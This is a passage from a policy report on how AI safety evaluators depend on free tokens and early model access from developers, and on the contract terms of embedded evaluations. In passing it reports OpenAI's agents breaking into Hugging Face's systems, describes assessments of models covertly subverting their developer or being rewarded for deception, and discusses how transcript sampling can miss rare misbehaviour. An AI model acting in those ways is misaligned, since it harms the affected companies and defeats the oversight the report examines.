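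Adamczewski and Bloom do not say who paid. Epoch says it funds its testing mainly through philanthropic grants and donations. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists a $600,000 grant labelled "Compute budget" from Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, in July 2026, which would have covered all the Astra attempts. It lists no free credits from developers. But Astra was not yet on sale when Epoch began testing it, so OpenAI must have arranged the access and may have provided some or all of the tokens free. Epoch did other work with OpenAI in 2026, including an audit of data for FrontierMath, its main set of mathematics problems. The money most likely came from philanthropy, but the $220,000 is better read as the value of the tokens at list price than as a sum Epoch paid.

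### Published figures for safety nonprofits

METR doesn't give an amount for its free tokens on its funding page, or a breakdown by developer. No annual total is readily available for METR or any other named safety nonprofit, though tax filings or audited accounts may contain one.

The nearest figure is the roughly $600,000 of METR's credits that thieves used in three weeks. At the prices in the worked example, that would pay for 24 evaluations without caching. The theft shows that METR's account could draw on at least that much, but not how much METR normally uses, so the figure can't be scaled up to estimate METR's yearly use. Epoch's compute grant is the same size and a more reliable figure, but it is cash and so would not count as in-kind support.

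The lack of totals makes it hard to compare groups. A funder that wants to know how much support a grantee gets can ask for its token counts by model and month and multiply them by the published prices. The grantee should be able to get these counts from its account records.

### The dependence share

The dependence share puts in-kind support in proportion to everything a group uses:

dependence share = value of in-kind support ÷ (cash spending + value of in-kind support)

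A group that spends $3 million in cash and uses free tokens with a list price of $1 million has a dependence share of 1 ÷ (3 + 1), or 25%.

The share falls under the other two values. The developer's actual cost of serving the tokens is unknown, but suppose it is 40 cents per dollar of list price. Suppose also that if the group had to pay, it would cut its use by a quarter and save a fifth on the rest by moving its software work to cheaper models. Its replacement cost would then be $1 million × 0.75 × 0.8 = $600,000.

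| Value used | Value of the free tokens | Dependence share |
|---|---|---|
| List price | $1,000,000 | 25.0% |
| Replacement cost | $600,000 | 16.7% |
| Serving cost | $400,000 | 11.8% |

A group that wants to look independent could choose the valuation that makes free tokens the smallest share of its resources, so the share means little unless the group also says how it valued the tokens. Serving cost is the least suitable basis for measuring dependence, because the share would fall if developers bought more efficient chips, even if the group needed the tokens just as much.

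Replacement cost comes closest to what the group would face if it lost free access, but it leaves out the work the group would give up. In the example, $600,000 pays for three quarters of the group's former use. The loss would be small if the missing quarter consisted of extra attempts at easy tasks, but larger if it was the group's only study of long, difficult ones. When the group reports the share, it should also describe the work it would drop.

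The share also understates how much more cash a group would need. At a share of *s*, cash spending would have to rise by *s*/(1 − *s*) to cover the same value. For the group in the example, the increase would be 33% at list price and 20% at replacement cost.

A single share doesn't show how many developers provide the support. A group that gets $250,000 of tokens from each of four developers has the same 25% share as a group that gets $1 million from one. If one developer stopped giving, the first group would lose a quarter of its free tokens and the second would lose all of them.

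### Why an unreleased checkpoint has no market price

Because developers do not sell unreleased checkpoints, there is no comparable purchase from which to infer a price.

A group can still count the tokens it used and apply the price of a similar released model, as Epoch did for Astra. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) noted that OpenAI did the same for an internal version of Astra, claiming that its work on each of ten mathematical problems cost less than $2,000 at GPT-5.6 Sol's prices. Epoch's experience shows that such an estimate can be wrong by a factor of two. Epoch's remedy, described in *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), is to recalculate the costs once the developer publishes its prices. That will not work for a checkpoint the developer never releases. In that case, a group could give a range, using the prices of the developer's cheapest and most expensive comparable models.

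Even an accurate token price would cover only the computing, not the chance to test the model before its release. Replacement cost can't measure the value of this early access, because no amount of money would let the group continue the work if the developer refused. Serving cost leaves out the risk of a leak and the time the developer's staff spend setting up the access, which only the developer can estimate.

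Valuing unreleased models at token prices can therefore make the dependence share misleading. If the group in the example also used $30,000 worth of tokens on an unreleased checkpoint, its share would rise only from 25% to 25.6%, no matter how much its work relied on that checkpoint.

Describing the access separately is more informative. The group can say which developer provided it, for how long, whether the model's usual safeguards were off, whether the group saw hidden reasoning and how many tokens it used. It can also count the projects that would have been impossible without the access. Of METR's 22 listed assessments, 19 were partnerships, so at most 19 (86%) would have been impossible without it.

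## Recording and disclosing the support

A US nonprofit that receives free tokens may have to record them in its financial statements and its tax return, which follow different rules. It does not have to name the developer publicly in either document, and neither has an obvious place to report access to unreleased models. A group that wants readers to know about its ties to developers therefore has to publish more than is required.

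### US accounting rules for gifts in kind

The Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB) writes the accounting rules for American companies and nonprofits. Under its rules on nonprofit revenue (Subtopic 958-605), a nonprofit generally records a gift as revenue at fair value, which is roughly what the gift would sell for on the open market. In September 2020, FASB amended these rules with Accounting Standards Update 2020-07, which covers gifts in kind, or "contributed nonfinancial assets". According to the accounting firm Moss Adams (2021), the update added requirements for presenting and explaining these gifts but did not change when a nonprofit must record them or how it must measure them.

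Nonprofits must now report gifts in kind on a separate line in the statement of activities, their version of an income statement, and break the total down by type, as Nonprofit Accounting Basics' *Presentation and Disclosure Requirements in ASU 2020-07 for Gifts-in-Kind* explains. They must also describe how they valued and used the gifts and what restrictions the donors imposed.

Donated medicines were one reason for the change. Wipfli's *Answering FAQs around ASU 2020-07 and contributed nonfinancial assets* describes a concern that nonprofits were inflating the value of donated drugs to look larger and more efficient. Some had used wholesale market prices for drugs that the donors had forbidden them to sell in the United States. According to Journal of Accountancy's *FASB alters not-for-profit accounting rules for gifts in kind*, FASB now requires a nonprofit to name the market its prices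 came from if the donor has barred it from selling or using the gift there.

Free tokens are similar, because they have a list price but the recipient usually cannot resell them. Unlike the charities that overvalued the drugs, though, a safety nonprofit may be tempted to undervalue its tokens to look more independent.

### Asset, service or discount

Deloitte's *FASB Issues Guidance on Not-for-Profit Entities’ Presentation* quotes FASB's definition of nonfinancial assets, which includes supplies, intangible assets, services and the use of facilities or utilities. The accounting firm DMJPS lists software among typical gifts in kind. API credits could fit several of these descriptions, so a nonprofit and its auditor have to choose which one to use.

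Credits resemble an asset because they are a prepaid balance, like a gift card. They could also count as a service, because the nonprofit redeems them for use of the developer's models and computers. Or the nonprofit could regard itself as a customer whose price is zero, and record nothing.

Suppose a developer gives a group $100,000 in credits on 1 October, valid for a year. The group uses $30,000 by the end of December and $40,000 the next year, and the remaining $30,000 expires. The table shows a simplified version of each treatment.

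| Treatment | First year | Second year | What a reader could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asset | $100,000 revenue, $30,000 expense | $40,000 expense, $30,000 written off | The group still relies on the developer in the second year, although it records no new gift |
| Service | $30,000 revenue and expense | $40,000 revenue and expense | The developer offered $30,000 more than the group used |
| Discount | Nothing | Nothing | The whole gift |

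When a group should record free tokens may depend on how firmly the developer has committed to providing them. According to BDO's *FASB Clarifies Presentation and Disclosures by Not For Profit Entities*, unconditional promises of nonfinancial assets fall under the same rules as the assets themselves, so a group might have to record a guaranteed year of free tokens at the start. A developer that can cancel at will has arguably promised nothing, which favours recording the tokens as the group uses them.

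Tokens for testing the giver's own models are harder to classify. Under US rules, a contribution is a transfer in which the giver gets nothing of comparable value in return. A developer that supplies tokens to test its unreleased model gets the results, so an accountant might treat the tokens as part of a joint project. On that reasoning, METR might record the free tokens it uses for engineering but not those it uses for evaluations.

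### Tax returns and the British rule

Larger US charities file Form 990, a public tax return. The Internal Revenue Service tells them to leave donated services and the free use of equipment or facilities out of revenue, even if their financial statements include them. Gifts of property count as revenue. If these and other noncash contributions exceed $25,000 in a year, the charity must also complete Schedule M, where it lists them by type and reports how it valued them.

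Classifying credits as an asset or a service therefore affects whether they appear in the return's revenue. For example, MATS's *Financial Transparency* lists an estimated $35,000 in API credits received from Anthropic in late 2024. These would exceed the Schedule M threshold on their own if treated as property, but would be missing from both revenue and Schedule M if treated as a service.

Charities do not have to name donors on Schedule M. They report large donors on another schedule, but most can remove the names from the public copy. A new group's early support may be even harder to trace, because another charity, called a fiscal sponsor, often handles its money at first. MATS had a fiscal sponsor until 2024, and FAR.AI, an AI safety research nonprofit, had one for most of 2022. Anyone looking for credits from those years would need the sponsors' filings, which may combine many projects.

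British charities that follow the Charities SORP, the sector's accounting code, value donated services and facilities at the amount they would have paid on the open market for an equivalent benefit. They record this amount, which is close to replacement cost, as both income and expenditure. In the earlier example, tokens with a list price of $1 million would have cost $600,000 to replace, so a British charity might record $600,000 where an American one recorded $1 million. The British figure is a better guide to dependence, but outsiders cannot easily check it because it is based on the charity's judgement of what it would have bought.

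Funders in either country should ask for audited statements as well as tax filings. If a US group uses free tokens but its statements have no line for gifts in kind, the funder can ask whether the amount was too small to matter or the group treated the tokens as a discount.

### What safety nonprofits publish

MATS publishes more about its credits than most groups do. Besides the Anthropic gift, it lists a $100,000 award from Google in November 2025, $120,000 worth of ChatGPT Pro and Codex access from OpenAI in March 2026, and a gift of unstated value from the developer Thinking Machines. Google's award was about 0.5% of the $20.9 million in cash donations that MATS lists for 2025, so MATS could easily have replaced it. However, the list omits how MATS valued the gifts, when they expire and what conditions came with them. It also covers only computing, and MATS probably relies more on mentors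 who work at Anthropic and Google DeepMind than on donated computing.

Epoch AI's *Our funding* names donors who gave $70,000 or more, so it would leave out a gift the size of Anthropic's to MATS. It lists Epoch's projects with developers separately, without amounts, and may omit those worth less than $30,000. Epoch also says that it invests some of its money in semiconductor and AI stocks, a financial interest that a list of donors would not show.

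FAR.AI limits revenue from for-profit developers to 10% of its total and promises to publish the share that comes from consulting for them, according to *We are committed to transparency*. The policy does not mention free credits. If FAR.AI received credits and recorded them as a discount, they would not count towards the limit.

Evaluators have also begun to agree on common rules. *AI Evaluator Forum*, from Transluce, a nonprofit that builds tools for overseeing AI, announced a network of independent evaluation groups and a new standard, AEF-1. SecureBio, which helped write the standard, has published how it applies it. In every public report, SecureBio discloses whether it received funding, along with any other relevant conflicts of interest. It also lists the model versions it could use and says if its access was too limited to assess something important. Stating that there was no funding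 is useful because readers can't tell whether there was any if a report doesn't mention it.

A report could truthfully say that its authors received no funding and still leave out a large gift of tokens. *Audit Cards* (2025), a template for reporting on AI evaluations, reduces this risk by asking evaluators to state the computing, time and money they had, as well as their pay and conflicts of interest.

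Some ties to developers involve no gift. Transluce's *Fund scalable democratic oversight of AI* notes that developers have used its tools to align models such as Claude 4. That may be a good reason to support Transluce, but it also gives Transluce an interest in its relations with those developers that would not appear in its accounts or a list of donors.

Confidentiality can delay disclosure. The confidentiality levels in METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) also apply to information about funding. For the most sensitive projects, only the researchers directly involved know which developer METR is working with, and they refer to the model by a codename, so METR cannot always disclose its access at the time. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from Canada's industry ministry (ISED), also advises evaluators to withhold details that could enable misuse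 or spoil a test. Once a model is public, these reasons rarely justify hiding who provided access to it.

### Gifts from employees and other commercial ties

In an earlier fundraising post, METR said it would accept donations from individual employees of AI companies, within limits. For example, it excluded senior decision-makers and required that employees' gifts make up less than half of its funding. The post listed these donations and free model access as two examples of incentives that could conflict with METR's independence. METR has since stopped taking employees' donations but still accepts free tokens and model access.

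There was a case for the old rule, even though an engineer who gives away her own money probably has no say over METR's access and may be giving because she worries about her employer. Much of her wealth may be in company shares, which could lose value if METR published a damaging report. METR can also find other donors more easily than another source of unreleased models, so refusing employees' money removed the conflict of interest that was easier to remove.

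METR promises to disclose any remaining conflicts in the assessments themselves. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* describes the disclosure for METR's assessment of Claude Opus 5.5. METR disclosed that it had worked under an unpaid agreement, and that Anthropic could review and edit the summary but METR approved the final text. Readers learn more from this than they could from a funding page, because they see the conditions that applied to a particular finding.

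In a 2026 open letter, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the companies they assess. Accenture seems to fail this test. Anthropic pays Accenture directly for its work as an embedded evaluator, and the two companies already ran a joint business group under a partnership they announced in December 2025, as Tom's Guide points out.

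A rule about commercial business may not cover free tokens, since the recipient sells nothing and pays nothing. But a nonprofit that would need another $600,000 a year to replace its tokens could have more to lose than a consultancy with a small contract. Evaluators that hold consultancies to such a rule should therefore expect questions about their own in-kind support.

### The FrontierMath disclosure

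Epoch AI was late to disclose OpenAI's support for FrontierMath, a set of difficult, unpublished mathematics problems. Epoch announced the set in November 2024 without mentioning that OpenAI had paid for it. Epoch's paper acknowledged the support only after OpenAI announced, on 20 December, that its o3 model had answered 25.2% of the problems correctly, compared with a previous best of 2.0%.

In January 2025 a contractor complained in a post on the forum LessWrong, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, that the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about the funding. Epoch had made them sign confidentiality agreements and told them not to discuss the problems by email, to prevent leaks. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*, more than 60 people contributed, and most believed that only Epoch would use their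 work.

Epoch AI then explained the arrangement in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems, and had access to them and their solutions. Epoch was still preparing a holdout set of 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI would not receive. Epoch had needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the company's involvement publicly. It asked before the November announcement but got permission only shortly before OpenAI announced o3.

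Epoch's accounts of the contract differ. Tamay Besiroglu, its associate director, replied to the LessWrong post that the contract had prevented Epoch from disclosing the source of funding or OpenAI's access to the data. In its later statement, Epoch said it could have told contributors that an AI company was sponsoring the work. Both accounts could be true if the contract only barred Epoch from identifying OpenAI. In that case, Epoch could have told its contributors more than it did. Besiroglu said that Epoch had told some contributors that a company was funding the work, but had not done so systematically or named OpenAI.

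Because of the delay, the mathematicians could not choose whether to help OpenAI. The delay also cast doubt on the o3 score, especially because Besiroglu said OpenAI's promise not to train on the problems was only verbal. Meyer (2025), in *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’: OpenAI’s critics seize on math benchmarking scandal*, quoted the AI critic Gary Marcus, who accused OpenAI of making o3 look closer to human-level intelligence than it was. Epoch's lead mathematician thought the score was genuine but said Epoch could not vouch for it until it had tested o3 on the holdout set.

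The late disclosure most clearly damaged Epoch's relations with the mathematicians. One commenter on LessWrong predicted that people would no longer trust Epoch, but its largest funder, Coefficient Giving, gave it $8.5 million in April 2025, three months after the complaint. Our World in Data notes alongside its FrontierMath data that OpenAI funded the benchmark and that OpenAI's models are among those tested, but the same note would have been warranted if Epoch had disclosed the funding earlier.

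Epoch has since promised to tell contributors about industry funding and data access before they take part. Besiroglu said Epoch should have made openness with contributors a non-negotiable part of the contract. A group that accepts credits can likewise get permission to name the donor before using the credits.

### A model disclosure statement

A group should publish a full statement on its funding page and update it at least once a year. This example describes the imaginary group from the earlier calculations, which spends $3 million in cash.

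> From January to December 2026, Developer A gave the institute free use of its released models and, for eight weeks, of one unreleased model without its usual safeguards. The institute used $1,000,000 worth of tokens on the released models, at the list prices in force at the time. It estimates that replacing them would have cost $600,000. It used another $30,000 worth on the unreleased model, valued at the price of the most similar released one. It could not have bought this access. At these prices, the free tokens made up 25.6% of the institute's cash spending and in-kind support combined. The institute records free tokens in its accounts as a service when it uses them. Developer A may end this support at any time. It reviewed two of the institute's reports for confidential information before publication and asked for three redactions. The institute accepted all three, and none affected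 its conclusions. Developer A paid the institute nothing, and no one who worked on the reports owns shares in Developer A.

Each report on the developer's models also needs a shorter version of the disclosure, because many readers will never see the funding page. It could read, "Developer A provided the tokens and early access for this report free of charge, can withdraw both at any time, and reviewed the text for confidential information." If a contract forbids the group to disclose the support's value or one of its conditions, the group should say that it has left something out.

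### What disclosure cannot repair

A reader who learns from a disclosure that a quarter of a group's resources come from one developer still cannot tell whether, or how much, to discount a finding that favours that developer. Nor can the reader learn from it which studies the group never proposed because it feared losing access.

Disclosure also doesn't remove the giver's advantages. If Epoch had named OpenAI in November 2024, the mathematicians could have refused to take part, but OpenAI would still have had the problems and solutions. Some commenters on LessWrong pointed out that it could have used them to measure progress while developing its models, without training on them. A written promise not to do so would have been stronger than a verbal one, but outsiders would have struggled to check whether OpenAI kept it. The holdout set offered better protection because it kept 50 solutions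 from OpenAI.

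## Negotiating the terms of access to unreleased models and internal information

An evaluator that gets non-public access usually signs a contract with the developer that determines what the evaluator can examine and publish. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it, so each group has to negotiate its own terms.

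Those terms can change quickly. The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two unnamed people as saying that, as of 5 October 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over what evaluators published. Anthropic's chief executive had said in September that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". By 8 October Anthropic had reportedly become more flexible with some evaluators, and a week later it announced that it could not veto METR's reports. Anthropic said the account did not accurately describe all of its discussions. Still, a group that receives a restrictive first draft has good reason to ask for changes.

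### Scope and time

A strong scope clause lets the evaluator set its own questions within a broad subject and extend the work if it finds a gap. If the clause is weak, the developer chooses the questions, models and dates, and the evaluator cannot follow up anything unexpected.

OpenAI's pilots with outside assessors, which it announced on 16 November 2026, fall between the two. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, describes the arrangement with Apollo Research, under which six researchers will work inside OpenAI for four months. They will assess four claims about subversion, meaning a model's covert work against its developer's intentions:

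- Training did not give models an incentive to subvert.
- Strong tests do not elicit subversion.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- The reasoning behind it would be detectable.

Apollo's access covers only the agreed claims, models and periods, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. If Apollo found a different problem, it might have no right to the records needed to investigate it. METR has a narrower task, which is to look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding it for good results), but it has more freedom to set its own priorities within that run.

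Transluce's pilot with OpenAI lasts six weeks from early December, which will probably include a holiday period when many OpenAI employees are away. Transluce can request more access during the pilot, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce promises in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* to report what it asked for, what OpenAI declined and how this affected its conclusions. Any evaluator can ask for the right to report these things, which has no downside for the developer unless it refuses a reasonable request.

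The evaluator also needs the data early enough to use it. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Researchers from METR and Redwood Research then investigated at OpenAI's offices. They had planned to spend two days there but spent six, over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they had pointed out gaps. A strong contract would therefore count the evaluation period from the day the evaluator has working accounts and complete data.

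### Checkpoints and reasoning records

A clause is weak if it promises access to "a pre-release model" but lets the developer choose which one. In 2023 this reduced the value of METR's tests of GPT-4. OpenAI acknowledged, in a passage METR quotes, that the released version could handle longer texts and solve problems better than the versions METR had tested. These improvements were relevant to some of the earlier versions' weaknesses, so the tests could not show that the released model was safe.

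OpenAI later gave evaluators more access. For o3, it provided both early checkpoints and the final launch candidates, according to its answers in Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025). For GPT-5, it arranged outside tests of the model's ability to work alone for long periods, deceive people, plan laboratory work and carry out cyberattacks, as described in OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing*.

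A strong clause names each checkpoint, including the launch candidate, and specifies whether the usual safeguards are off and whether the evaluator can fine-tune the model. If the evaluation concerns the developer's internal use of AI, the clause should cover the most capable internal model and require the developer to tell the evaluator if a better one replaces it.

The contract should also specify which records of the model's reasoning the evaluator can see. Transluce will see raw chains of thought from a handful of models, including at least one internal-only model, and many transcripts from earlier training and testing. Apollo will see reinforcement learning records that include the rewards and, where available, the model's reasoning. It can use these to check whether a model was rewarded for deceptive behaviour, which might not be clear from the finished model's answers.

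Who chooses the transcripts matters as much as how many there are. A developer could select a large but unrepresentative set, even by accident. If an evaluator draws *n* transcripts at random and a behaviour occurs in a proportion *p* of them, its chance of seeing at least one example is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If a behaviour occurs once in 10,000 transcripts, a random sample of 1,000 has about a 10% chance of including at least one example. The evaluator would need about 30,000 transcripts for a 95% chance. It should therefore ask to draw its own random sample from the full set, without a low cap on the sample size.

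### Computing

Developers usually supply the compute for tests of unreleased models, because they rarely let the models leave their own systems. OpenAI will pay for the compute in Transluce's pilot and provide devices and a temporary workspace. It has also promised Apollo the tools and compute its tests require.

If a clause offers "reasonable" computing and lets the developer approve each large experiment, the developer can restrict the work without formally refusing anything. A stronger clause sets a budget in tokens or computing hours, guarantees a minimum speed and lets the evaluator bring its own software. Transluce, for example, has permission to use some of its own tools and tests.

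The budget should cover the analysis of records as well as the tests. A person who spent ten minutes on each of 30,000 transcripts would need 5,000 hours. If each transcript contained 20,000 tokens, a model that costs $4 per million input tokens could read them all for $2,400, but models can miss things. The researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered far less reliable than people. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) quotes one of them, Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote that the agents' reports were often wrong or overconfident.

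A developer is unlikely to let an evaluator send secret transcripts to a rival's model, so the evaluator may have to use the developer's own models to look for evidence against them. The evaluator can reduce this problem by asking to install an open-weight model on the developer's computers and comparing its results with theirs.

### Confidentiality and choice of staff

The 2023 pilots took place under a non-disclosure agreement, and METR had neither the right nor the responsibility to tell anyone outside the companies what it found.

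The Indian Express reports that some newer contracts also bar evaluators from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. Companies routinely ask this of the firms they work with, but its effect on an evaluator depends on how the contract defines confidential information. If the definition covers everything the evaluator learns, the developer can block any report by withholding consent, even if the contract has no separate clause requiring approval to publish.

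A strong confidentiality clause lists the types of information it covers and sets a date when the duty ends. It doesn't cover the results of the evaluator's own tests, and it lets the evaluator report a serious danger to the developer's board or to the authorities. Anthropic's list of subjects excluded from discussion with METR is fairly short, and on other subjects its employees can talk to the METR team as they would to a colleague who works on alignment risk.

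Developers also want control over the people who see their secrets. Each member of Transluce's embedded team needs OpenAI's approval, and OpenAI can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflict-of-interest problems. The developers have discussed having employees watch embedded teams at work and barring evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also lists "cool off periods" among its protocols.

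These restrictions have an understandable purpose, but they are harder on small groups. If a group of five embeds two people at OpenAI and cannot use them on work with Anthropic, it loses 40% of its staff for that work. The group should ask the developer to limit its grounds for rejecting someone to a short list. It should also make sure that any restriction applies only to the embedded individuals and ends after a fixed period.

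### Contact with employees

Employees can tell an evaluator which records exist, which tests people inside the company distrust and what nobody has checked. A strong clause on staff interviews lets the evaluator speak privately to any employee who is willing and commits the developer not to punish those who talk. A weak clause lets the developer choose whom the evaluator meets and sit in on the conversation.

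OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo can speak to, though Apollo can suggest others. If another employee contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). This may discourage employees with the most worrying information from coming forward, because they could not discuss it with Apollo without OpenAI finding out.

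Apollo also cannot publish what it learns from an OpenAI employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it (OpenAI calls this attestation) or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from reports based on an employee's mistaken remarks, but it also lets OpenAI keep accurate remarks out of print. A better rule would let Apollo publish unconfirmed remarks, labelled as such and without naming the employee, alongside OpenAI's response.

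In October 2026, METR asked developers to allow private interviews with staff, Reuters reports. The month before, evaluators had called for protection from retaliation in a public letter signed by more than 200 researchers.

### Publication approval

Publication approval means the developer must consent before the evaluator publishes. The developer can therefore block a report or delay it until interest in the model has faded. A clause protects the evaluator least if it gives the developer approval over the whole text with no deadline, and most if it gives the evaluator control of its conclusions and a date after which it can publish.

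Evaluators at the lowest of Anthropic's three levels of access need the company's approval. Anthropic says this requirement is for new evaluators, while they learn how its models operate and establish a working relationship. SecureBio is still at that level, even though it has already published a pilot review of one of Anthropic's risk reports. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom after its next review. SecureBio should ask for the criteria in writing before that review, or the decision could depend on whether Anthropic liked it.

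OpenAI says that it doesn't seek approval over the full text of evaluators' reports. But Transluce has agreed not to publish any results about internal-only models, and it has editorial control only over a report on released models. If Transluce found that an internal-only model deceived people, it couldn't tell the public. It could tell the OpenAI Foundation board's Safety and Security Committee, which will receive the unredacted findings.

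Some delay in publishing is reasonable, because an evaluator may find a security weakness that others could exploit. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's principles for assessors include time to fix findings before publication. The contract should limit that time. METR gave the companies a draft of its *Frontier Risk Report* one week before publication, as notice rather than for approval, and made minor edits in response to their comments.

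A developer's comments can change a report even when the developer has no veto. METR and Redwood edited the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone of their Hugging Face report after feedback from OpenAI. They said that, apart from redactions of non-public information, nothing important to their conclusions was removed. An evaluator can keep the draft it sent to the developer and publish a list of the main changes, so readers can judge how the feedback affected the report.

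### Redaction and the right to describe it

A right to redact a report gives a developer less power than a right to approve it, but a broad redaction clause can have almost the same effect. Transluce's agreement allows OpenAI to request redactions of intellectual property and "other non-public information", which covers almost everything an embedded evaluator learns. Anthropic can require METR to redact information only if it falls into narrow categories that they defined in advance, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026).

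Apollo's agreement instead restricts OpenAI's reasons for requesting removals. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but it can't request a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Damaging evidence is often confidential too, so OpenAI could cite confidentiality to remove it, and Apollo would struggle to show that OpenAI had a different motive.

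An evaluator needs the right to describe redactions. If its agreement didn't let it disclose that something was missing, readers would take an incomplete report for a complete one. METR can say publicly whether it thinks Anthropic's redactions were justified, as long as it does not reveal the redacted information. Apollo and Transluce can explain how redactions affected their conclusions.

METR's earlier pilot shows why the evaluator should report all redactions. In the *Frontier Risk Report*, METR mentioned only those it considered highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. It acknowledged that this judgement was subjective and that the companies had removed several interesting details that supported its main claims. A count of each company's redactions would have given readers more information.

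An evaluator can also see the redacted parts of a developer's own report. For its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR read five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version of its February risk report and received answers to more than two dozen questions. METR tried to mark each place where non-public evidence influenced its conclusions, so readers who don't want to rely on that evidence can discount those parts.

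A clause that combines the stronger terms could read:

> The evaluator decides the content of its report and may publish it 30 days after sending the developer a draft. During that time the developer may require the removal of customer data, legally privileged information, details of model architecture and unfixed security weaknesses. It must give a reason for each removal. The evaluator may publish the number of removals, the type of information removed and whether it agrees with the removals.

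### Exit and termination

Companies in METR's *Frontier Risk Report* pilot could withdraw at any time until they approved the use of their non-public information, and METR could not have told readers that they had withdrawn. The report names Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI as participants, but readers cannot tell from this whether another company joined and left.

The option to leave silently may have helped persuade four competitors to take part in something none of them had tried. But a company that expects a bad result has the most reason to leave, so the companies that remain may look safer than the industry as a whole. If a developer insists on being able to withdraw, the evaluator could ask for a withdrawal deadline that falls before it has any results to share.

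A strong termination clause requires the developer to give notice and allows the evaluator to finish tests already under way, keep its notes and publish what it has found. It also lets both sides announce that the work has ended. Under a weak clause, the developer can stop at any time without notice or explanation. For a nonprofit that has hired staff for the project, three months' notice would be worth more than a slightly larger token allowance.

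A process for settling disputes can make termination less likely. Transluce can take a disagreement about access or redactions to its contact at OpenAI, then to the company's executives and the Safety and Security Committee. It can also go directly to the committee. The committee is independent of OpenAI's management but is part of the foundation's board, so it is not an outside arbitrator.

### Four agreements compared

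The table summarises the public terms of four sets of agreements. The 2023 column covers METR's pilots with OpenAI and Anthropic.

| Term | 2023 pilots | METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, 2026 | Anthropic's three levels, October 2026 | OpenAI's pilots, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Early versions of models; for GPT-4, no final version or fine-tuning | Most capable internal models, raw chains of thought, information on internal use | Narrow investigations at the lowest level; roughly employee-level access at the highest | Selected models, checkpoints and records, which differ by assessor |
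| Publication | No right to disclose findings | No company approval of the public report | Approval required at the lowest level only | No approval of full text, OpenAI says; Transluce cannot publish on internal-only models |
| Redaction | Everything under NDA | Companies could remove non-public information | Narrow categories at the highest level | Confidential information |
| Describing limits | No right to do so publicly | METR noted redactions it considered highly relevant | Evaluators at the upper two levels can challenge redactions publicly | Apollo and Transluce can explain the effect on their conclusions |
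| Payment | Developers gave computing credits | METR took no fee | METR takes no fee; Anthropic pays Accenture | Transluce takes no fee; OpenAI pays for its computing |

Between 2023 and 2026 evaluators gained both access and the right to publish. The METR pilot early in 2026 was an important change because METR previously had to submit certain evaluation reports to companies for approval. Anthropic's highest level goes further on access and gives METR an explicit right to dispute redactions. Its written terms are the strongest of the four so far. Only METR has it, and Anthropic decides who else gets it.

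OpenAI's pilots are harder to rank because their terms differ so much. Transluce must stay silent about internal-only models, while Apollo has to deal with attestation. OpenAI says it intends to do two assessments with METR, but the agreement on one of them is only preliminary. Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, will help OpenAI monitor and debug training. The work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, although Goodfire will also publish some findings, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work. It may well improve safety, but the public should not expect the same kind of report from Goodfire as from Apollo.

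### Who pays for embedded evaluation

Anthropic pays Accenture directly, while METR pays its six embedded employees from its own funds, most of which come from donations. If each employee cost $300,000 a year in salary and overheads, METR would spend $1.8 million annually. It can afford this after raising $71 million in six months, but most safety nonprofits could not. A developer that gives access only to evaluators it does not pay therefore favours those with rich donors.

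Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building this kind of evaluation. That figure covers more than Accenture's fees, so it does not show how much Accenture will earn from Anthropic. Anthropic acknowledges that there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation. According to *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026), the company has said that pooled or government money would be better than paying an evaluator itself. With a pooled fund, a developer could not punish an evaluator by ending its contract, although it could still refuse access unless the law gave the evaluator a right to it.

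The direct payment is awkward under Anthropic's own definition of independence, which rules out holding equity in Anthropic or depending on it financially or operationally. Accenture is large enough to survive without Anthropic's fees, but Faculty, the specialist AI business within Accenture that is doing the work, could come to depend on them much more.

Anthropic also says that evaluators need expertise, sufficient access and freedom to publish without prior restrictions. Evaluators at its lowest level do not have that freedom, because Anthropic must approve what they publish. SecureBio's current arrangement is therefore incomplete by Anthropic's own standard.

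Transluce and its staff accept no payment from OpenAI, but the free compute is in-kind support, and Transluce should estimate its value and disclose it. Apollo usually charges its clients fair market value, so the four assessors may not all work on the same financial terms.

### The dispute over employee-like access

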